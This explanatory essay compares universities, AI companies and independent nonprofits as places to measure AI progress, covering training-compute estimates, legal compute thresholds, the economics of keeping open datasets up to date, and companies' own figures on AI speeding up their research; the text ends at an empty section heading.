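# Where to study AI progress: universities, AI companies and independent research organisations

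## What AI trends research is and who carries it out

AI trends research systematically measures changes in what goes into building AI models, what the models can do and how people use them. It also includes forecasts that extrapolate from those measurements.

Researchers watch training compute more closely than any other input. It is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns from its data, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950. The institute estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in the database, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

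AI trends research also measures cost and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level chosen. It also tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. The largest one it knows of, an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as the field's common unit). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

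Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models to compare them. Epoch AI collects results from more than 40 benchmarks and combines them into a single index. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour.

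AI use is the hardest of these to observe from outside. Polls help, as do spending figures when they are published. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that governments use such numbers to judge how their countries compare and to plan electricity grids. Other researchers also build on them. For example, Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its counts of notable models from Epoch AI's database. Some laws now depend directly on these numbers too.

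### Laws that count operations

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

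The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The model's developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

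In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for counting the operations used to train a model, even though the concern is what the model can do: this figure roughly tracks capability, developers know it before release, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest developers. The researchers concede that the link to capability has weakened as companies find gains outside the main training run, for instance by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

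A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Jaime Sevilla, speaking as director of Epoch AI, put that reduction at about threefold a year in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^25 FLOP could take only about 3 × 10^24 a year later, well under the EU's threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. To do so sensibly, it needs someone to produce current figures for both trends.

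### Estimating a training run from outside

When a developer does not publish its training compute, an outsider can work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Erben and colleagues give the number of chips as 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips never sustain their peak, because they wait for data to arrive from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide puts the typical share for large runs at 30–50%. Suppose the outsider does not know how long the run lasted, and falls back on the two to four months that Erben and colleagues call usual. With middle values, 40% and 90 days, the sum is:

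16,384 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The lowest assumptions (30%, 60 days) give 2.5 × 10^25 and the highest (50%, 120 days) give 8.5 × 10^25. Every value in that range is above the EU threshold and below the American one, so the rough estimate would be enough for legal purposes.

A second method, based on the model's size and the amount of training data, lets us check the hardware estimate for Llama. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data), two to run the model forward and four to work backward and correct it. Multiplying six by parameters by tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama, and Erben and colleagues report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The hardware estimate was a quarter to a third too high, which is good for a calculation with two of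 its four inputs guessed.

Llama is an easy case, though, because Meta disclosed so much. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Researchers can't use the second route without parameter counts and dataset sizes. They can still use the hardware route, but they have to guess how long training took and often how many chips it used.

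That leaves what Sevilla calls "detective work". For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI guessed how many chips Google had and how long it had used them. Its researchers also plotted benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute they knew, then used the trend to estimate Gemini's compute from its scores. Both methods gave roughly the same figure, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that the figure could still be off by a factor of five, so the true value could be anywhere from 10^25, the European threshold, to 2.5 × 10^26, well above the American one.

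Epoch AI grades each entry to show this uncertainty. The grades mean 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3 ("confident"), 10 ("likely") or about 31 ("speculative") of the estimate. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, since the estimate depends on second-hand reports. Estimates for small models can be uncertain too. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for one week on a single chip but did not report the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Each entry therefore requires someone to read the paper, identify the chip, look up its speed in the right format and decide how far to trust the result.

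An outsider's estimate may also differ from the figure the law requires. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines for developers, uses the same hardware formula and allows companies an error of 30%, but it also counts compute used outside the main training run. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples that it keeps private, and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, including the 90 discarded examples that outsiders cannot see.

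Researchers sometimes get useful data from disclosures that companies make for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI had estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models, but it had data from just one company and one year. It could extend the comparison when two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending in order to sell shares to the public.

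### Five places to do the work

A university employs its researchers as faculty, staff or students, and pays for them from its own budget, grants and gifts. The researchers largely decide what to publish, though journals and conferences decide what to accept. The AI Index comes from a university.

Researchers at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can measure models and working habits that outsiders have to guess at. Their employer decides what they can release, usually through publication review, an internal check that a paper or post must pass first.

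An independent nonprofit employs its own staff and gets most of its funding from donations. Epoch AI, which volunteers started in 2021, also does commissioned work for companies and governments, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI decides what to publish and says it publishes all of its research by default.

Commercial data firms employ analysts and sell their findings to customers, and each firm decides how much to release for free. Pilz and colleagues say that one such product, SemiAnalysis's database of data centres, is closed to public analysis.

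Government institutes pay their researchers from public funds and publish what the institute, or the ministry above it, approves. They also pay for outside expertise. The Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts to advise on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which led to the study by Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla. The study carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

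Researchers often work across these types of organisation. Pilz and three colleagues wrote the supercomputer paper, and their affiliations are Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Why open data tends to go stale

An open dataset is a public good because many people can use it at once and its makers cannot easily keep out those who don't pay. The National Research Council's *Economic Overview of Open Access and the Public Domain* (2004) gives the periodic table as an example. Everyone benefits from it, and its originator had no good way to charge for it. Each potential funder of a public good can hope that another will pay, so together they tend to fund less of it than its users would find worthwhile.

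Science partly gets around this by rewarding researchers with reputation, a system that the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) set out to explain in *Toward a new economics of science*. Its central custom is to credit whoever publishes a finding first, and those who repeat or update the finding rarely get much recognition. A scientist who wants the credit has to publish, so, as Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) argue, this rule of priority rewards disclosure even where nobody can charge for the knowledge.

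Unlike a discovery, which is made only once, a database of AI models needs new entries every month and corrections to old ones. According to the AI Index chapter, its yearly totals may shift as Epoch AI adds new and historic models, and they do. The chapter's PDF lists 50 notable American models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web version of *Research and Development* (2026) lists 59.

From these two ideas in the economics of science, we can infer that a database will get too little upkeep, though not none. Upkeep is the continuing work of adding, checking and correcting entries. Users won't pay for it because they can have the data free, and academic credit went to whoever published the first version, so a researcher who spends a year fixing chip counts has little to show a hiring committee. A firm can fund upkeep by restricting the data and selling access, but then the data stop being a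 public good. Otherwise, somebody has to subsidise the work. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, saw a persisting need for public subsidy of open science in general. Epoch AI's database runs largely on private donations.

Researchers choosing between the five settings disagree on four points. The first is which kind of organisation can maintain a large dataset for years after researchers have received credit for the first publication. The second is what funders get for their money, and in particular whether donors, clients and employers distort the findings. The third is whether access to a company's internal data is worth a limit on what researchers may publish. The fourth is whether peer review, prestige and pay improve the research or mostly determine who is willing to do it.

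## The case for universities

The main argument for studying AI progress at a university is that academics can choose what to investigate. A professor with tenure, a post that the university can end only on narrow grounds, can spend years re-examining a widely used figure and publish the result even if it annoys people. University researchers also have no model or chip to sell. They can work with students, who do research as part of their training, and with colleagues in economics and statistics who have long experience of similar problems, such as tracking the price of a product that keeps getting better.

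In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They accept that universities can no longer compete with companies in building the most advanced AI. They think universities should concentrate on judging research quality, tracing where data come from, checking whether others can reproduce results, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they are partly arguing for their own employer. But AI trends research fits their description well, because many of its figures come from companies that gain when AI looks impressive.

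### What universities have built

The AI Index, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the broadest of the university projects. Its ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), runs to about 430 pages and covers topics from research to public opinion. According to the report, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while employment of older developers kept growing.

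A small team puts this together: an editor-in-chief, a research manager, three affiliated researchers and two students. A steering committee of 18 oversees the team. Most members work at universities, but the committee also includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, the institute relies on philanthropy. Business Data Solutions' summary of the index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), lists its supporters as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, the data firm Quid, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021) records a grant of $78,000. So the index has no product to sell, but it is partly funded by Google and OpenAI, whose models it tracks.

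The team depends on Epoch AI for more than its model counts. The first fourteen charts in the research chapter all credit Epoch AI, and the team thanks six companies, including LinkedIn, GitHub and McKinsey, for supplying other data. Stanford itself mostly selects, checks and explains the data, which is close to what Chesterman and Loy want universities to do. But if Epoch AI stopped updating its database, the index would have little data on who builds which models.

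The Foundation Model Transparency Index, also based at Stanford, gathers its own evidence. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on how much they disclose. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 indicators, each worth one point, on matters such as training data, training compute and usage, and applied them to 13 companies. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies could contest their scores before publication, and the whole process took a year.

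*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has eight authors, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Stanford HAI, which has its own donors, is one of the institutes behind the project, according to the website of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In October 2025, one of the lead authors took a job at Google, one of the companies the index scores. The team had settled the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

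The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. However, new secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so some of the drop comes from a harder test. Regardless of how the indicators were scored, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

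The 2024 edition went better and shows what an academic project with some standing can achieve. Companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each because the researchers had asked. Several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time, so outsiders no longer had to estimate them.

MIT FutureTech, a group that spans MIT's computer science laboratory and its business school, works on the narrower question of how much of AI's progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure. Six of the seven authors were at MIT and one was at nearby Olin College.

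The researchers trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Combined, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

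The researchers then compared the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the researchers could account for a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. If this is right, a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, such as the threefold that Sevilla gave Filan, cannot hold at every scale, and developers with small budgets have gained much less than the headline figure suggests.

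The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and Llama 3.1 405B is about 14,000 times bigger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a total factor of 6,930 from the same project, presumably from another version of the paper, so the total can double when the assumptions change.

A second MIT paper shows what economists' methods can add. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, wanted to know how fast AI is getting cheaper for a given quality, and fitted an equation of this form:

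log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

Price is the cost of running a benchmark on a model, performance is a rescaled version of the model's score, and c is the rate at which the price changes for models that perform equally well. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

Cheaper chips and lower seller margins explain part of that. To exclude the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any firm can download and run these, so competition keeps prices close to cost. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining change, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

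Their estimate of 5 to 10 times is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900. This is partly because they counted every token a model used to finish the benchmark, whereas earlier estimates used the price per token. Newer models often cost less per token but use far more tokens. The sample is uneven, with 93 models for a benchmark of science questions but only 19 for one of software engineering. Still, other researchers already build on the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate of efficiency gains.

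### When a free scientist is the better choice

Good projects at universities don't prove that a university was the best place for them. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) used a model to compare a university with a firm directly, with fields like drug development in mind. In the model, an idea passes through a series of stages, each of which succeeds with probability p, and only success at the last stage yields a product, worth V.

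At each stage a scientist can follow the line that leads to the next stage or wander off into something more appealing. A university lets the scientist choose. With probability α the scientist prefers the useful line anyway, and the wage is R, what the scientist could earn in another profession. A firm makes the scientist follow the useful line every time. Doing unwelcome work costs the scientist z in lost satisfaction, and this happens with probability 1 − α, so the firm has to pay R + (1 − α)z. The expected value of a stage is therefore:

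firm: p × value of next stage − R − (1 − α)z

university: α × p × value of next stage − R

Subtracting one from the other cancels R and α, so the firm is the better host whenever p × value of next stage is greater than z.

Suppose there are three stages, with p = 0.6, α = 0.8, R = 0.5, z = 6 and a final product worth 30. The firm then pays a wage of 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.7, and the university pays 0.5. We work backwards from the last stage because each stage's value depends on the next.

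| Stage | p × value of next stage | Value at a firm | Value at a university | Better host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 16.3 | 13.9 | Firm |
| 2 | 0.6 × 16.3 = 9.78 | 8.08 | 7.32 | Firm |
| 1 | 0.6 × 8.08 = 4.85 | 3.15 | 3.38 | University |

Early on, the reward is distant and unlikely, so saving on wages matters more than keeping everyone on task. Starting at the university gives a 17% chance of success, compared with 22% if the firm does everything, but it is still the better choice because the higher chance of success would cost the firm more than it is worth.

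But the example depends on a very large pay gap. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Stern of biologists with several job offers, who gave up roughly 20–30% of salary for jobs with more scientific freedom. With a gap of that size, the firm in the example should host all three stages. Aghion and colleagues reply that such a study leaves out scientists who wouldn't consider a firm at any salary, and that firms also have to pay the people who direct the work.

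Their other reply seems stronger to me in the case of AI trends research, where checking one number often opens up a new question.

In an extended version of the model, a scientist who strays from the planned work sometimes starts a new line of research. The firm's advantage then has to exceed z plus the expected value of those new lines. In the example, if that value is above 3.78, the university should keep the second stage too. Something similar happened in the MIT work on algorithms, where the researchers set out to break down an existing estimate and ended up questioning whether one number could describe progress at all.

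The model also predicts that work will move to firms as it gets closer to a product. Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, began at Berkeley and later became a company.

Each stage in the model gets its value from the next, and the last stage produces something to sell. Upkeep does not fit this pattern. The March update of an open database leads only to the April update, and no final product covers the wages. We could treat each update as a last stage with a high value to users, in which case the test favours directing somebody to do it.

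A university could offer bonuses instead, but this is expensive because it would have to pay them even when the scientist would have done the work anyway. With the numbers above, getting a free scientist to do the useful work every time would cost 6, compared with the firm's 1.7. Academic credit won't provide enough incentive. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites research across many fields showing that academics poorly maintain the code they share. The AI Index comes out every year partly because Stanford runs it with an editor and a research manager, an arrangement closer to the model's firm than to its university.

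### The shortage of computing power

For years, university researchers have had far less computing power than companies and limited access to the leading models. Houssard cites a finding by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson that companies had built all ten of the largest models by 2023. A year later, in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues asked whether the gap threatened academics' ability to scrutinise AI as well as contribute to it.

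The gap between companies and universities is wider in the latest figures. Of the 102 notable models from 2025 in the AI Index, companies built 93 on their own, universities built two on their own, and companies and universities built five together. Other organisations built the remaining two. Epoch AI selects these models by hand, using criteria such as record performance or many citations, so the list does not include every model, but the selection is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

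Academics can pay to use many of these models but often can't look inside them. Developers released 81 of the 102 without their training code. The most common form of release, used for 47 models, was an interface that lets outsiders send requests and get answers. Only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models, and none published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

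Measuring AI takes much less computing power than building it, which gives academics a good reply to part of this objection. The MIT researchers tested ten years of algorithms on models small enough to train on a single chip. The transparency index depends more on people reading documents than on chips, and AI can now do some of the reading. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted a report. For each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information the team had found on eight. Experts still had to check its findings, because some seemed relevant but weren't.

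The reply is harder to defend for benchmarks, which can be expensive to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to the AI Index would have paid for 26 tasks. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* (2025) records a larger grant of $1.92 million over two years for a Stanford group to develop better ways of measuring capabilities. That would cover only about 640 such tasks, with nothing left for salaries.

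The o3 run was an extreme case, but frontier costs have generally been rising. Although the price of any given score fell, the MIT team found that the cost of running the best models of the day grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning before answering. An evaluation that costs $1,000 would cost $9,000 two years later at the lower rate and $324,000 at the higher one. Even $324,000 is tiny next to a $35 billion data centre, but it is a lot for a university department that wants to test every new model.

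A department can save money by waiting. If the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, matching last year's best result costs a fifth to a tenth of what it did. A year's delay is acceptable for studying how progress happened, but not for telling a government what the newest models can do. A department can also use results that someone else has paid for. The MIT team didn't have to run the benchmarks in its price study because Epoch AI had already run them and published the scores and token counts.

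So the reply holds for small experiments, reading documents and analysing published data, but less well for testing new models as they come out. No research grant will buy the parameter counts, training times and records of internal use that companies keep private. To get those, a researcher has to work at the company or wait for it to publish them.

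## The case for AI companies

An AI company has training and staff records, logs of what customers ask its models to do, and models it hasn't released. A researcher who joins the company can study all of these with more computing power than a university could offer, and can take the results to the people who decide what to train next.

### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

The best-known early study from inside a company needed little of this access. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez asked how quickly the largest training runs were growing. They chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces these criteria.

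The post used the petaflop/s-day as its unit, which is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. It doubled about 18 times in a little over five years, or once every 3.4 months (the post originally gave 3.5). Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

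The finding quickly reached OpenAI's leadership. Garfinkel notes in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might plausibly arrive soon. Garfinkel replied that the data could easily support the opposite view. If recent progress depended on compute growing this fast, progress should slow once developers can no longer afford the growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had already questioned how long such growth could last.

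OpenAI extended the series backwards in 2019 by adding older models, but doesn't seem to have updated it since. Both authors moved to Anthropic, which Amodei now runs. A group around Jaime Sevilla, many of whom later built Epoch AI, continued the work. They estimated the compute of each training run as OpenAI had, but included more models and later years, and found that compute doubled about every six months.

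Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold growth a year means a doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's figure. The difference matters a lot for forecasts. Over five years, OpenAI's rate gives growth of about 200,000-fold, while Epoch AI's gives about 3,000-fold.

"AI and Compute", which Amodei and Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018, started the most important data series in the field, on the compute used to train AI models. Outsiders were able to keep the series going because Amodei and Hernandez had worked mostly from published information. The companies' more recent work uses data that nobody else has.

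### What customers do with AI

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, which shows what kinds of work people use its model Claude for. An automated tool built on Claude summarises conversations so that staff don't have to read them, then matches them to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. The tool also separates conversations in which the user hands over a task ("automation") from those in which the user works through it with Claude ("augmentation"). Anthropic releases the resulting percentages as open data.

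In the first report, 37% of conversations were about computing and mathematical work, most of it programming. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks in the catalogue.

Anthropic has people's actual conversations with AI, while a pollster would have to ask them how they use it. People often misremember what they did, and their answers wouldn't be detailed enough to cover thousands of separate tasks. However, outsiders can't check whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly, or tell who was asking. A student with a question about tax law may look just like an accountant.

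The index mainly gives shares of use, and Anthropic, like the other companies Wan and colleagues scored, doesn't publish detailed totals, so changes over time are hard to interpret. If programming fell from 40% to 30% of conversations while total use doubled, programming would still have grown by half. The index also covers only one company's customers. If programmers prefer Claude to its competitors, programming will make up a larger share of the index than of AI use as a whole.

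### Companies measuring their own research

OpenAI has started to measure how much AI speeds up its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, tracks the company's use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay. Across the research staff, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

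Both figures were soon out of date. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), median use had reached $2,400 a day in October, and agents were working a combined average of 5.7 days per researcher per day. At that rate, the median researcher would use the $78,000 that Open Philanthropy gave the AI Index in 2021 in about a month. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These are list prices, and running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less, but few universities could give a researcher anything close to these amounts.

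Spending and running time are weak measures of progress, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time yields 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but it had also acquired much more computing power over that period.

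OpenAI's measure of success is more informative. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks researchers had given to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

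Outsiders can test agents only on tasks they set themselves, and usually only on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It also describes the capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". OpenAI can study work its researchers needed done, including work on models it hasn't released.

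The success rates have two problems, though. The first is that researchers changed what they gave to agents between March and October. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task. If the share of training-run checks rose from 10% to 39%, overall success would rise from 30% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved at all. The real mix is more varied, and the agents almost certainly did improve, but without a breakdown of the tasks, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from the change in tasks.

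Some outcomes are also unclear, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI left these out of its September charts. If a third of outcomes were unclear and agents succeeded at half of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. An outsider who doubts the classifier can't rerun it, because the session records are private.

Some of the most useful evidence came from interviews. The Rundown AI says that OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". In the September report, OpenAI describes a change that nobody outside the company would have known to look for. Several teams had seen fewer people come to their office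 hours for help with experiments, and one had stopped holding them.

The September report also contains an accidental experiment on pausing AI development. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is Astra's earlier allocation and B is everyone else's, then:

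0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra therefore had about a quarter of these chips before the restrictions, but the total fell by only about 2% afterwards. If a government restricted one dangerous model, the company might move its chips to other models. This evidence covers only one week at one company, but regulators need evidence of this kind and can't collect it from outside.

### Different answers from different companies

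Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had been rising steadily, and the new model scored above that trend. Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

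This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figures. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to improve a model, and agents make it ten times faster. The other four-fifths takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.80 + 0.02 = 82% of the original time, which makes research only about 1.2 times faster. OpenAI similarly warns in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use.

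The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. We can't use this figure to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because it is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on work that researchers chose to hand over.

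Each company also has its own reasons to prefer a particular answer. OpenAI had publicly set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI itself judged that the goal had been met. Google published its finding in a safety report, where a large acceleration could have been a reason for stricter precautions. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using a looser standard than the report, or the situation may have changed in the month between the two. Outsiders can't tell which without the internal index and the records behind it.

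### Letting outsiders in

Companies can answer some of these doubts by inviting outsiders to work with their data. OpenAI runs three programmes for economists. Its economists in residence join the research team part-time, lead their own research and advise on the company's work. The current three are Annie Liang of Northwestern University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. Graduate students can join as visiting researchers, and the current ones are from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard.

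The third programme, the Economic Research Exchange, supports outside researchers' own projects on how AI is changing work, firms and the economy. Its first cohort has 19 researchers, working alone or in small teams. OpenAI hasn't picked only people who expect dramatic effects, since one member is Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whose earlier work with Danish records found that AI chatbots had hardly changed workers' earnings or hours.

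OpenAI chooses the participants, however. It describes the Exchange as "independent inquiry" and requires projects to protect privacy, but its programme page doesn't specify which data participants can use or whether the company can block a paper. Those terms matter more than the word "independent". An economist who can see usage logs and publish freely has something no university can offer, but that advantage is much smaller if they get only a prepared summary or need approval to publish. Participants who want to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be.

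An outside evaluator can test a company's claim about itself. METR examined Anthropic's research and published its assessment in November 2026. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment to rely on. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on those parts.

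Anthropic has offered to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they can monitor its training, safeguards and development over the long term, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI said it would support similar reviews. Evaluators with that access could check a classifier against the original sessions, which would settle many of the doubts about OpenAI's success rates. Their contracts would determine whether they could publish their findings.

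### What happens if the company stops

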